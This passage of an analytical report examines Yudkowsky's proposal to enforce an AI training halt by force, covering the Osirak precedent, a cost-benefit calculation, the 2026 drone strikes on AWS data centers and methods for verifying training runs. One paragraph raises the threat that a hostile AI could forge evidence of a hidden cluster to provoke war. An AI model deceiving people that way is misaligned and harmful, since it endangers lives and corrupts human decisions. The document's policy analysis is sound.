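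VICE argued more convincingly that if the United States or China bombed a data center in the other, the result would be war, "full stop". The Pentagon had just shot down a Chinese balloon, it added, and could not be expected to ignore an attack on San Antonio. This argument only partly applies to Yudkowsky's proposal, since he wanted China in the coalition and wrote that the Chinese government would have to see that the United States was not seeking an advantage. If China stayed out, though, his proposal would mean the kind of attack VICE described. VICE also objected that nuclear weapons exist and have killed people, while the AI that Yudkowsky feared was hypothetical.

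A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum imagined Xi Jinping announcing that AI was about to end the world and threatening to bomb Silicon Valley's data centers unless the United States dismantled OpenAI within six months. The critic put the chance of American compliance below 1 percent, arguing that Washington would suspect a bluff and fear that giving in would invite more ultimatums from Beijing and everyone else. The United States would probably speed up its AI work and hide its data centers, and at the deadline China would have to back down or start a war. The critic accepted that a group of treaty members differs from one state making a sudden demand, but thought a nuclear-armed country outside the treaty would see little difference.

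The same critic argued that a world frightened enough to risk nuclear war would have better options, such as spending trillions of dollars on AI safety or cutting the offending country off from chips, trade and the internet. Yudkowsky could accept most of this, since he would strike only after diplomacy had failed. He has a weaker answer to the critic's point that an AI that already wanted to be rid of people could fake evidence of a hidden cluster in a nuclear-armed country, leading the coalition to start the war for it. The critic conceded that the proposal made sense for someone nearly certain of doom, which most of the forum's readers were not.

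Some of those readers thought the plan was not unusual because every serious treaty is backed by force. Others pointed out that governments mostly enforce their treaties with sanctions or by withdrawing their own cooperation, and that bombing a country that never signed a treaty is not enforcing the treaty against it.

### What Yudkowsky said he meant

Yudkowsky answered the charge of advocating violence on 30 March. He wrote that all law rests on force, since people who defy it go to jail and guards will shoot those who try to escape. He argued that an effective treaty may likewise require sanctions that starve families, or a war. He cited George Orwell, who hated the euphemisms governments use to hide deaths, and said he had stated the potential harm openly so that honest opponents could argue that it was too great.

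But he also held that lawful force differs from what people ordinarily call violence. He thinks many local zoning laws are wrong, for instance, but he would still condemn anyone who shot a city councillor for enforcing them.

In the next day's note, he ruled out the first use of nuclear weapons and explained that "some risk of nuclear exchange" meant the risk that the other country would start one after a conventional strike. He also agreed with his critics that most international agreements bind only the countries that sign, and that threatening to bomb a non-signatory would be "extraordinary".

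This concession is hard to reconcile with the previous day's note. The United Nations Charter forbids states to use force against one another's territory, except in self-defence or when the Security Council authorises it. Russia, the holdout in Yudkowsky's example, can veto such authorisation. A strike on a Russian data center could hardly be lawful in the way a city's zoning rules are.

By 2026 Yudkowsky based the distinction on different grounds. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* he described acceptable force as predictable and avoidable, and said it should come from a short list of known sources. A strike that a coalition has announced years ahead can meet that description even if the target hasn't signed anything. Meeting it doesn't make the strike just, as Yudkowsky acknowledges, because a peasant who must hand over two-thirds of the harvest also faces predictable force. One reader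 of the essay added that states often use force capriciously, so government backing guarantees little.

Yudkowsky was also still correcting misquotations. He complained that opponents said he had called for "bombing" data centers, and that some said "nuking" them. The claim about nuking is false. "Bombing" is a fair name for the act, but it leaves out his conditions. He wanted states to do it, under a ban already in force, against a site that broke the ban. Without those conditions, the word could just as easily describe an attack by a private individual. TIME had given him one day to write the article, and he thought he had worded the proposal carefully.

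### Osirak

Yudkowsky cited as a precedent Israel's attack on Osirak, a research reactor that France had sold to Iraq. On 7 June 1981, eight Israeli F-16s destroyed the reactor in under two minutes, before it had started running. Without the raid, he wrote, Iraq might well have had nuclear weapons when it invaded Kuwait in 1990.

No treaty authorised the raid. Iraq, unlike Israel, had signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members without nuclear weapons promise not to build them and accept inspections. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 487 (1981)* condemned the attack as a "clear violation of the Charter", and the Council's voting record shows that all fifteen members, including the United States, voted in favour. A state outside the treaty had bombed a member of it, which is nearly the reverse of a coalition enforcing a ban on an outsider. Yudkowsky had cited Osirak only to show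 that a state had once done something comparably extraordinary, and it is an adequate example of that.

Some of his defenders on the forum noted that neither this raid nor Israel's 2007 strike on a suspected Syrian reactor had led to a war. Others replied that in both cases a nuclear-armed state had attacked one without nuclear weapons, and that nobody was proposing to bomb Russia.

The raid's effect on Iraq's nuclear programme is disputed. The political scientist Dan Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq*, argues that it delayed the programme very little. Even the most sophisticated bomb needs about 5 kilograms of plutonium. Estimates of how much the reactor could make in a year ranged from 1 kilogram, according to the CIA, to 8, according to Israel. French technicians were always at the site, and diverting enough plutonium for one bomb would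 have required about 1,200 separate movements of highly radioactive rods in their presence. France also supplied the fuel and could have cut it off.

After the raid on Osirak, Iraq's nuclear programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Saddam Hussein brought back the country's leading nuclear physicist, whom he had imprisoned, and told him to build a bomb in secret. Iraq stayed in the treaty so that inspectors could keep confirming that Osirak was in ruins while work on the bomb continued elsewhere.

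Reiter also sets out the best opposing case, in which Jeremy Tamsett argues that destroying the reactor forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to enriched uranium, a harder route, and that Iraq still had no bomb in 1991. Reiter answers that Iraq would have had no bomb by then even without the raid, because it had not yet solved several problems in designing the weapon. If Reiter is right, Yudkowsky's claim about Kuwait fails.

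Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, drew on new Iraqi sources and found mixed effects. The raid led Iraq to start a covert weapons programme, but it also pushed Iraq onto the slower technical route. Even so, Iraq was on the threshold of a bomb ten years later. Reiter dates Saddam's order to build one to 1979, before the raid, but he relies on a former Iraqi nuclear scientist whom several others have accused of exaggeration or worse. *Operation Opera Redux*, from the Modern War Institute at West Point, the US military academy, uses Osirak to illustrate the "preventive war paradox", in which an attack succeeds as an operation but leaves the attacker less safe in the long run. On this account, Iraq might eventually have built a bomb if a much larger attack, the 1991 Gulf War, had not stopped it.

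The effect of an attack depends largely on how advanced the target's program is. In the Belfer Center policy brief *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, Braut-Hegghammer suggests that a country at the start of its nuclear research may decide after an attack that a bomb is not worth the trouble, while one that has mastered the technology can rebuild quickly and has a new reason to hurry. A country able to run a frontier training cluster would probably be closer to the more advanced case, because its engineers would survive the loss of the building and know how to rebuild.

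Anyone rebuilding after a strike would still need chips, which gives Yudkowsky's plan an advantage over Israel's strike on Iraq's reactor. Iraq replaced the reactor with centrifuge technology from West Germany, but a coalition that tracked every GPU could make restocking a data center much harder. Without such controls, a strike would cause a delay of perhaps the time it takes to fill another data center.

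### When a strike would save lives

Readers on the forum argued about how likely doom had to be to justify such a strike. One called the plan insane for anyone who put the probability below 20 percent. Others thought 10 or 15 percent could be enough. A rough calculation, with numbers invented for this report, shows what else they disagreed about.

Let p be the chance that a forbidden training run kills everyone, and s the chance that a strike prevents this. Let q be the amount by which the strike raises the chance of nuclear war, and f the share of humanity that such a war would kill. If nobody strikes, the expected share of people killed is p. If the coalition strikes, it is roughly p(1 − s) + q × f. The strike lowers expected deaths when p × s is greater than q × f.

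If s = 0.8, q = 0.1 and f = 0.3, the expected death toll from war is 3 percent of humanity, and p has to be above the break-even point of 0.03 / 0.8, or 3.75 percent. That point changes a lot when s, q or f changes.

| Chance the strike works (s) | Added chance of nuclear war (q) | Share of people the war kills (f) | Break-even p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.375% |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 3.75% |
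| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 18.75% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 15% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 75% |

Yudkowsky believed p would be close to 1 for a powerful enough system, and at that value a strike is the better option even in the last row. If VICE was right that an attack on China or the United States means certain war, and if the war went nuclear, q would be 1. The break-even point would then be 37.5 percent for a strike that works four times in five.

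However, the forum's percentages were mostly for AI as a whole, while p is the risk from one run in one building. Someone who puts the total risk at 20 percent might give a particular cluster 1 percent. At that figure, the strike would save 0.8 percent of humanity in expectation and kill 3 percent. But the formula counts only deaths. Anyone who thinks extinction is worse than the deaths it involves, because nobody would be left to rebuild, should accept a strike at a lower p.

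It also assumes that the coalition knows what it is bombing. If there is only a 50 percent chance that the building holds a forbidden training run, the break-even point doubles to 7.5 percent. An AI that could forge intelligence reports would make the odds worse.

One strike might not be enough. If the coalition has to strike five times, each time with a 10 percent chance of nuclear war, the chance of at least one war is about 41 percent. If the five strikes together still have an 80 percent chance of preventing the catastrophe, p now has to exceed about 15 percent. Osirak suggests this worry is realistic, and Braut-Hegghammer doubted that repeated strikes could be a lasting solution even against countries without the bomb.

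The calculation's largest omission is the coalition's resolve to carry out its threat. It starts when the data center already exists, by which point the threat has failed. If everyone believes the coalition, nobody builds and the policy kills no one. If a government builds because it thinks the coalition is bluffing, the halt fails if that guess is right, and a wrong guess may lead to the war that Yudkowsky's plain speaking was supposed to prevent.

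### The 2026 exchange on law and force

Yudkowsky wrote *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* in April 2026, after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house. Most of it argues that such attacks are useless as well as wrong. He argues that a ban on superintelligence fails unless it works everywhere. If someone ruins one company, its rivals buy the chips it would have bought, and if Altman were gone, others would carry on. Shutting down 5 percent of AI research would slightly delay everyone's death rather than save 5 percent of the victims. In his view, only states acting together could apply force in every country.

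Yudkowsky's test case this time was North Korea. He imagined that it had stolen chips and built a data center that nobody could monitor. He argued that diplomats should tell North Korea, sincerely, that it was terrifying the United States and China, and that the two countries would destroy the data center with conventional weapons unless it was shut down. He doubted that North Korea would respond with a nuclear attack, since it would not survive the retaliation. He would take the risk anyway, because otherwise any country with a few nuclear weapons could wreck the arrangement that he believed was keeping everyone alive.

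An opponent who replied online agreed with him about the Molotov cocktail but denied that international law could do any better. North Korea had signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty and still built nuclear weapons. In 1994 Ukraine gave up the nuclear warheads on its territory in exchange for written assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain. Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of Ukraine in 2022, and no other country sent its army to defend Ukraine. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, but employed tens of thousands of people to develop such weapons until the early 1990s, and Western intelligence missed the programme for most of that time.

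Commenters had answers to some of this. North Korea badly wanted a bomb, yet it first tested one twenty-one years after signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the treaty may well have slowed it down. Yudkowsky had guessed in 2023 that making superhuman AI safe might take about thirty years, so a twenty-year delay would be worth a great deal to him. But other countries did let North Korea succeed in the end. Reiter quotes an American general, Gary Luck, who expected an Osirak-style raid on its nuclear sites to provoke an invasion of South Korea. Fear of retaliation can evidently deter a stronger country for a long time.

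The commenters said that other countries had sent Ukraine a great deal of material help, and that nobody thought the war threatened the human species. The 1994 assurances also contained no promise to fight. Ukraine is still a stronger objection to Yudkowsky's proposal than the other two cases, because Russia's nuclear weapons were a large part of why other countries stayed out of the fighting, and his coalition would have to act despite such weapons.

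The Soviet programme is a different kind of failure, because the Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors and the West could not punish a breach it had not seen. One commenter replied that an AI treaty would be easier to police because its members could trace large quantities of chips.

The opponent also thought governments see AI as a race that somebody can win, whereas they always knew that both sides would lose a nuclear war. The commenters agreed but thought this could change. Officials who expect AI to bring better drones and more surveillance have no reason to risk a war over it, but they might behave differently if they expected it to replace humanity.

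The history on both sides of this exchange comes from governments that did not believe everyone was about to die. It shows that states tolerate serious breaches by nuclear-armed countries when they think they can live with the result. Whether they would tolerate a breach that they thought nobody could survive is unknown, and no clause in a treaty could make them think so. (Some of the old critics had meanwhile come round to threats of their own: in 2025 Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang co-wrote a strategy in which rival states deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage each other's projects.)

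### The strikes on Amazon's data centers

A month before Yudkowsky's essay, on 1 March 2026, Iran sent drones against working data centers in the Gulf that belong to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing division. Iran was then at war with the United States and Israel. AWS at first said only that "objects" had started a fire, according to the Reuters report in Tuoi Tre News' *Amazon cloud unit's data centers in UAE, Bahrain damaged in drone strikes*. On 2 March, in a statement that W.Media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes* reproduces, AWS said that drones had "directly struck" two of its facilities in the United Arab Emirates and that a drone that came down near a third, in Bahrain, had damaged it. Some later accounts, including Kahn (2026), *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, count all three as struck.

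The drones damaged the buildings and cut their power, and in some places the water used to fight the fires caused more damage. Banking and payment services, delivery apps and transport systems failed.

According to *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026), AWS announced on 15 September that it could not recover the data held only in one of its three zones in the Emirates. Its Bahrain region was in effect offline. By then most customers had resumed operations in other regions, using backups or copies they could still reach, and AWS was replacing the equipment.

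The attacks settle one practical doubt about Yudkowsky's proposal by showing that a few drones can put a large commercial data center out of action for at least six months, without bombers or nuclear weapons. A training run that existed only in that building would be lost.

But most of Amazon's customers moved, and an AI developer could do the same. Developers routinely save copies of a half-trained model, so one with a copy in another city would lose some weeks of work and the use of the chips. In the calculation above, s is high only if the developer has no second cluster, so the strike would again depend on control of the chips.

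The attacks provide almost no evidence about deterrence, because Iran was not enforcing a rule that Amazon or the Gulf states could have obeyed. Iran said it had targeted the Bahrain site to identify the part such centers played in "supporting the enemy's military and intelligence activities", according to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*. The owners' response is more instructive. Amazon set about rebuilding. The Emirates is considering underground data centers, according to the headline of Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. Iraq also responded to the bombing of Osirak by hiding and dispersing its facilities.

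The attacks are also a poor guide to the risk of war from striking a nuclear-armed country at peace. Iran was already fighting the United States, and neither the Emirates nor Bahrain has nuclear weapons.

Iran may not have known what it was hitting, either. The American military uses AWS, including to run an unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude, but *Bombing Clouds* (Buzatu, 2026), a legal analysis, finds nothing in the public record showing that the damaged sites were doing military work. Cloud companies shift computing from place to place and deliberately keep outsiders from seeing what runs where. A coalition could probably identify a huge cluster that a government had built for one forbidden run. But if the run were inside an ordinary commercial data center, the coalition might have to bomb the building without being sure that the run was there, and the strike could knock out half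 a country's payment systems.

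## Could a forbidden training run have been detected?

The two sides disagreed from the start about whether anyone could detect a forbidden training run. Max Tegmark thought large GPU clusters were easy to police because they are visible from space, while Geoffrey Hinton said it was very hard to verify whether people had stopped. Both could be right, since Tegmark was talking about detecting the buildings and Hinton about verifying what people do inside them.

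### The size of GPT-4's run

Outsiders often estimate that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 Nvidia A100s, each with a peak speed of 312 trillion operations a second, the figure given in *GPT-4 Predictions*. Chips in a large run fall well short of their peak because they wait for memory and for one another. Epoch AI puts the typical rate at 30 to 50 percent. At 35 percent, the whole cluster performs

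25,000 × (312 × 10^12) × 0.35 ≈ 2.7 × 10^18 operations a second.

At this speed, the 2.1 × 10^25 operations that Epoch AI estimates for the run would take 7.7 million seconds, or 89 days. That is close to the length Lee gives, though the figures may all come from the same few leaks.

An A100 draws up to 400 watts, so the chips alone would need up to 10 megawatts. The other server components and the cooling might bring the total to 15 or 20 megawatts.

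### What outsiders could see

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how small a data center must be to escape outside notice. Cooling equipment is usually what makes one recognizable. A site that produces 10 megawatts of heat needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which are common on very large buildings. But 10,000 of Nvidia's H100s, the faster successor to the A100, fit into about 2,000 square metres, and cooling towers look odd on a building that small. In one test, an image classifier found every data center above 10 megawatts and missed every one below, although the sample contained only four of the smaller sites. GPT-4's cluster was above 10 megawatts, in the range the classifier detected.

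Electricity records could also reveal large data centers, because few customers draw a steady 10 megawatts day and night. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers of that size worldwide, which is probably an undercount. Cryptocurrency mines and some factories use power similarly, so inspectors would follow some false leads, but they could visit a thousand or so sites. A site a hundredth of that size would not stand out among millions of ordinary commercial customers.

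Sales records are more useful for learning who owns AI chips than where the chips are. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them, but the data centers it has located hold only 15 percent of the total.

Faster chips have since narrowed the margin. On H100s at the same 35 percent utilization, a run of GPT-4's size needs about 7,700 chips for 90 days and draws about 8 megawatts, already below the line. A developer who could wait a year would need only 1,900 chips and 2 megawatts. That slower run would be possible during an indefinite halt, but it would not fit within a six-month pause.

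Satellite images can help estimate the size of a computing cluster, as Epoch AI did for the one that trained GPT-4.5, a later OpenAI model. But even a perfect image doesn't show what a cluster is computing. The same chips can train a new model or run a finished one for customers, which is called inference. The letter's pause covered only training, so enforcing it would have required a way to tell training from inference.

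### Shavit's scheme

A proposal for this, which gave the Future of Life Institute its idea for chip firmware, came out in the same month as the letter. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, described how inspectors could check what a chip had been doing without learning its owner's secrets. (Chinchilla was a language model that DeepMind had trained.)

During training, each chip holds a piece of the model and updates it at every step. Under Shavit's scheme, the chip's firmware would copy that piece to storage at random moments and compute a hash of it, a short fingerprint that an altered copy would not match. The developer would keep the copy, and the fingerprint would either stay on the chip, where only the firmware can change it, or go to a server the inspectors trust.

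The developer also has to keep a transcript of the training: the data in order, the settings, and versions of the model saved along the way. When inspectors find a fingerprint, the developer must produce a transcript that leads to it. The inspectors then rerun a few short stretches, starting each from one saved version and checking that it ends close to the next saved version. The match won't be exact because small hardware errors make repeated runs drift apart. All of this happens on an isolated cluster that both sides trust, so the inspectors learn whether the transcript is genuine and whether the run broke the rules, but never see the data.

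Inspectors could detect a forbidden run by examining a small random sample of a company's chips. Suppose a company owns 100,000 H100s and secretly completes a run of GPT-4's size in 30 days. Even at full speed, the run takes about 8,100 chips, or 8.1 percent of the total. If each chip takes a snapshot once every ten days on average, 95 percent of the chips used will hold at least one by the end. A chip picked at random therefore has a 0.081 × 0.95, or 7.7 percent, chance of exposing the run. The chance that none of n chips exposes it is 0.923^n, which drops below 10 percent at n = 29, so inspecting 29 chips a month would give a 90 percent chance of detecting the run.

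A snapshot proves a violation only if it was taken after the run crossed the legal limit, so Shavit promises reliable detection only for runs that reach twice the limit. A regulator can allow for this by setting the limit at half the size of the runs it wants to detect reliably.

Shavit assumed 10 million chips worldwide and a forbidden run of 10^25 operations. Catching it would take about 232,000 chip inspections a year and 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. With 20 million chips, the staff would have to double, but it would still be a small bureaucracy.

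In 2023 most of what the scheme needed did not exist. No AI chip had firmware that logged a model's parameters. No known method of checking transcripts was secure against a determined cheat, and researchers had already published attacks on the closest existing one. There was no register of who owned which chips and no neutral cluster for the checks. Inspectors also couldn't reliably tell AI training from other heavy computing such as climate modelling, so some chips would have had to be exempt. Companies already owned hundreds of thousands of chips, many without the necessary security features. Shavit called the proposal a high-level design and listed these gaps as problems for others to solve.

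### What was ready and what was not

Researchers have since examined the options in much more detail. Scher and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, surveyed them in November 2024. Two larger studies followed in July 2025: *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, and *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Scher and colleagues published the draft treaty in November 2025.

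| Assessment | Ready | Needs development | Access that states must grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | Inspectors who count chips and install cameras; interviews; whistleblowers | Most other methods, often for years | Entry to data centers |
| Baker and colleagues | Whistleblower programmes, interviews, national intelligence | Logging on chips, taps on the network between them, power sensors | Monitoring devices beside the chips; contact with staff |
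| Harack and colleagues | Outside estimates of a state's chips and power supply | Checks on what data centers compute, within about five years | Verification hardware in data centers; a jointly checked data center |
| Scher and colleagues | Continuous inspection of chips gathered at monitored sites | Tamper-resistant monitoring inside the chips | Lasting physical access to every large group of chips |

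The detection methods that were ready required no new technology. An inspector can visit a data center, count the chips and install a camera to show that none are removed. Whistleblowers can also report a forbidden run, although Baker and colleagues warn that their value depends on how many people know about it and how loyal those people are. These methods might have been enough for the letter's purposes in the spring of 2023, because a company with hundreds of employees would have had to keep a run secret for about three months, and some of those employees probably shared the fears expressed in the letter.

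RAND's paper describes six layers of verification, three technical and three that rely on people, and argues that they reinforce one another because they are largely independent. If three independent methods each catch half of all violations, a violation escapes all three one time in eight. But a government that can frighten its engineers can both silence whistleblowers and coach interviewees, in which case using whistleblowers and interviews together catches few more violations than using one of them.

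Some of the technical methods are closer to being usable than others. A chip that writes answers for customers sends out very little data compared with one in a large training run. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggested dividing chips into groups of, for example, 128 and throttling the connections between groups. The chips could still serve customers but could not efficiently train a large model together. They thought this needed only minor changes to existing equipment, and that engineers could design and test a tamper-proof monitoring processor in under two years and attach it to chips already in use.

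The Oxford study by Harack and colleagues concludes that states could not verify rules on data center computation today, while Scher and colleagues believe their draft treaty would be technically sufficient if states adopted it now. Much of this apparent contradiction comes from differences in what states would have to accept. Harack and colleagues seek checks that protect even military secrets, and they make deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including that developers can spread one run over many small sites with little loss. The treaty would put inspectors next to the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten note that if the inspectors still can't tell what some of the chips are doing, the treaty has those chips switched off. This makes verification possible immediately, but the owner can lose the use of a very expensive machine.

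### Listening to the power supply

A newer method, based on a building's power draw, would require much less of the owner. In a large training run, thousands of chips compute and then pause in unison to exchange results, about once a second, so the building's power draw rises and falls with them. Inference doesn't produce this pattern, because requests arrive and finish at different times.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether a meter on a building's power supply could detect the rhythm of a training run. The rhythm drifts because each training step waits for the slowest chip, so they borrowed a technique from sonar and gravitational-wave research for tracking drifting signals. When the operator did not try to hide the training, the method detected at least 96 percent of runs, with false alarms in 1 percent of five-minute samples.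 The meter needs to take only two readings a second, and inspectors can protect it from tampering by the operator.

They then simulated eight ways of disguising a run, and only one worked well. In its strongest form, it hid the training in up to 73 percent of five-minute samples, but over a full day the meter still detected at least 87 percent of such runs. In small-scale tests, the disguise also required roughly two to four times as much computation to train an equally good model. This is progress, because Scher and Thiergart had thought in 2024 that identifying training from power consumption would probably be difficult if a determined state tried to hide it.

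However, the power data came from a model of a data center, and other computing work that uses power in a regular rhythm can also set off the alarm. The full-day test used a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent, which would produce about one false alarm a day across a thousand monitored sites. Inspectors would have to treat an alarm as a reason to look inside the site.

The method also looks for the building's main job, which takes 90 percent of the computing power in the simulation. Even an innocent site has four small training runs in the background, each using 1.25 percent. By Lee's figures, a run of GPT-4's size, spread over about three months, would use only about 1.4 percent of Microsoft's Atlanta site. A run that was the largest in the world in 2022 would therefore be hard to distinguish from the background runs with this meter. Meters on individual racks might help, but inspectors would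 need many more of them.

### Better algorithms

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms have cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a developer would need a ninth as much after two years. The table applies the rate to GPT-4, assuming a 90-day run on H100s that operate at 35 percent of their peak and draw about one kilowatt each.

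| Time since the limit was set | Operations needed | H100s | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1 × 10^25 | 7,700 | 8 MW |
| 6 months | 1.2 × 10^25 | 4,500 | 4.5 MW |
| 2 years | 2.3 × 10^24 | 860 | 0.9 MW |
| 4 years | 2.6 × 10^23 | 95 | 0.1 MW |

The site in the third row needs no cooling towers, and its chillers look like those on a hospital or a supermarket. The one in the last row fits in a 12-metre shipping container, so nobody would find it in satellite images.

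The effect is modest for a six-month pause and worst for a halt as long as the one Yudkowsky proposed. It is less serious for a rule that forbids only models stronger than the best existing ones, since those take far more computation than GPT-4 did. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4.5 took between 40,000 and 100,000 H100s.

Under the draft treaty's limits, the sixteen H100s that anyone may keep unmonitored would take almost six years to reach the ceiling of 10^24 operations. But if the computation needed for training kept falling on trend for four years, the same chips could do in 26 days what had taken almost six years. Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven.

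### Chips that nobody can trace

Apart from interviews and spying, all of these schemes work only on chips that the inspectors know about. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that verification fails first at finding hidden chips. They think better records could account for most of the 4.5 million chips without an identified owner, leaving about a million. If the remaining chips are about as fast as an H100, they could carry out some 130 training runs of GPT-4's size at once.

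Untraced chips aren't necessarily smuggled, and no single owner is likely to have more than a fraction of that million. But the 860 chips in the table would fill only about 110 ordinary eight-chip servers, which would be much easier to divert than the thousands of servers that OpenAI used. Scher and Thiergart's inspections also depend on governments stopping smuggling, because cameras in declared data centers can't record chips that were never delivered there.

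Governments could track new chips more easily than existing ones. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced chips, three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, and one Dutch firm, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. With so few suppliers, states could follow each new chip from the factory or, as a last resort, stop production. These measures would help enforce an agreement from the day it began, but they would not cover chips sold earlier.

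### Military secrets

A state that lets inspectors into a commercial data center may still refuse to let them into a military one. It has better reasons to refuse than in nuclear arms control, because the data and models in a military data center are themselves secret. Russia could let Americans inspect its missiles under the START treaties because the main thing to check was their number.

Some methods would limit what inspectors see. Shavit suggests taking sampled chips to a neutral site, with their storage removed, so that no inspector enters the building. Harack and colleagues propose that the state's machines produce sealed digital records as they work. The state later brings the underlying data to a data center that both sides have checked. Software there tests whether the data match the seals and whether the work followed the rules, and only the result leaves the building.

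A simpler version already works. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) reports that the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic have shown that organisations can jointly inspect a program, then run it on one another's private data without revealing the data. Harack thinks the underlying technology is probably good enough for commercial models, but would not rely on it if the United States or China tried hard to break it. A fuller system would take a few more years.

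Baker and colleagues point out that an agreement could treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt, as nuclear inspectors do. This helps if one country refuses. If every major power keeps its military sites closed, they all look guilty, and nobody has learned anything. (Whether China would open any of its sites is a separate question.)

### Anthropic's view in June 2026

Anthropic, one of the companies whose training runs a pause would stop, described the difficulty in *When AI builds itself*, published on 4 June 2026. The piece is mostly about AI systems taking over AI development, but it ends by arguing that the world should have the option of slowing or pausing it. A pause would require well-resourced labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions and to check that the others had stopped.

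Anthropic calls detecting a breach a lower standard than verification, but still considers it much harder for AI than it was for other technologies. Training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos", and their inputs are general-purpose, so owning them doesn't prove a breach. Anyone who secretly continued while others paused could also take the lead. The equipment and trust behind earlier arms control systems, such as the one for the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, took decades to build, and Anthropic says we don't have that much time.

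The comparison with silos is fair for a run of GPT-4's size, but less so for the largest ones. Koopmanschap and Barten think a cluster of 100,000 H100s would be difficult to hide even for someone who was trying, though they can't rule it out. An operator can still hide the purpose of a cluster that size, so the point about general-purpose inputs matters more here. Unlike a silo, which has one use, a data center can switch from serving customers to training a new model without any change visible from outside.

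The point about time is more open to dispute. Harack and colleagues cite the same missile treaty as a case where new verification methods made an agreement possible, and they expect five years of serious work to be enough for data centers. But they are estimating how long it would take to develop the tools, while Anthropic also counts the time rivals need to learn to trust the tools. Anthropic also has an interest in the answer, because it says it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, and that commitment does not require it to act until somebody can verify a pause. However, it does not call the problem insoluble, and it says it will help build the missing verification systems.

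### What was undetectable in 2023 and what still is

In the spring of 2023, outsiders could have found a cluster big enough to train a successor to GPT-4, but they could not have shown from outside that it was training one. On-site inspections and interviews, using existing methods, could have gone a long way towards showing it, but no agreement gave anyone the right to enter. Even with permission, nobody knew how to check a developer's computations reliably while keeping its data and models secret.

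Developers can now prove some things about their models to an inspector without revealing the models themselves, at least if the inspector isn't a hostile great power. In simulations, a power meter can also identify a large training run. Both methods still need to be tested against people who are seriously trying to cheat.

Three kinds of run remain very hard to detect: one on a thousand or so untraced chips in an ordinary-looking building, one using a small share of a huge commercial site that inspectors cannot enter, and one inside a closed military facility. The first has become easier to hide since the letter came out, because training a model of the same ability now takes fewer chips and there are far more chips that could go untraced. By Shavit's figures, the world had fewer than two million AI chips in 2022, about a tenth of Koopmanschap and Barten's current count.

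## Has China behaved as the critics predicted?

Inspection matters most when a country might cheat or refuse to join, and in 2023 most critics of the letter were worried about China. They expected Chinese developers to reach GPT-4's level soon and to keep going even if American labs paused. No American lab did, so nobody can know how China would have responded. But there is now a record of how fast Chinese models improved, what Beijing chose to regulate, and how it reacted when prominent Americans called for a slowdown in 2026.

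### What Beijing restricted in 2023

The letter had at least a little support in China. Yi Zeng, an AI researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, reportedly signed it. In May 2023 he and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of Baidu who had moved to Tsinghua University, also signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. Two professors could not commit Baidu or the government to anything, though, and no Chinese company offered to pause. (No American company did either.)

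On 11 April 2023 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published draft chatbot rules that the Carnegie Endowment thought companies might be unable to meet. If a model produced forbidden content, its provider would have had three months to retrain it to prevent a repeat. The final rules, which the regulator and six other agencies issued in July, were milder. They dropped the deadline and called for effective measures to improve accuracy, where the draft had required accuracy itself. Services that could sway public opinion still needed a security assessment.

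The final rules also exempted companies and institutes that developed generative AI without offering it to the Chinese public. Neither version limited computing power or capability, so a lab could train a model of any size if it didn't offer the model to the public.

Baidu presented Ernie Bot in March 2023 but could not open it to the general public until 31 August, after regulators had cleared it. The delay was nearly as long as the six-month pause the letter asked for. Baidu kept training its models in the meantime, and in October it unveiled Ernie 4.0, which its chief executive said was as good as GPT-4.

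Even if he was right, a six-month pause that began when the letter came out would have ended a few weeks earlier, so the institute's claim that six months was too short for others to catch up holds up fairly well. The critics' prediction that Chinese labs would soon pass GPT-4 would have come true during a two-year pause, but not a six-month one.

### Export controls and Chinese training

The critics also assumed that nobody could prevent a Chinese training run. The US government had been trying to restrict China's access to the necessary hardware since 7 October 2022, when it began requiring licences to export advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment there. The rule covered chips that combined high computing speed with connections to other chips of 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia responded with the A800 and later the H800, versions of its best chips with slower connections, which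 it could sell to China until the government tightened the rule in October 2023.

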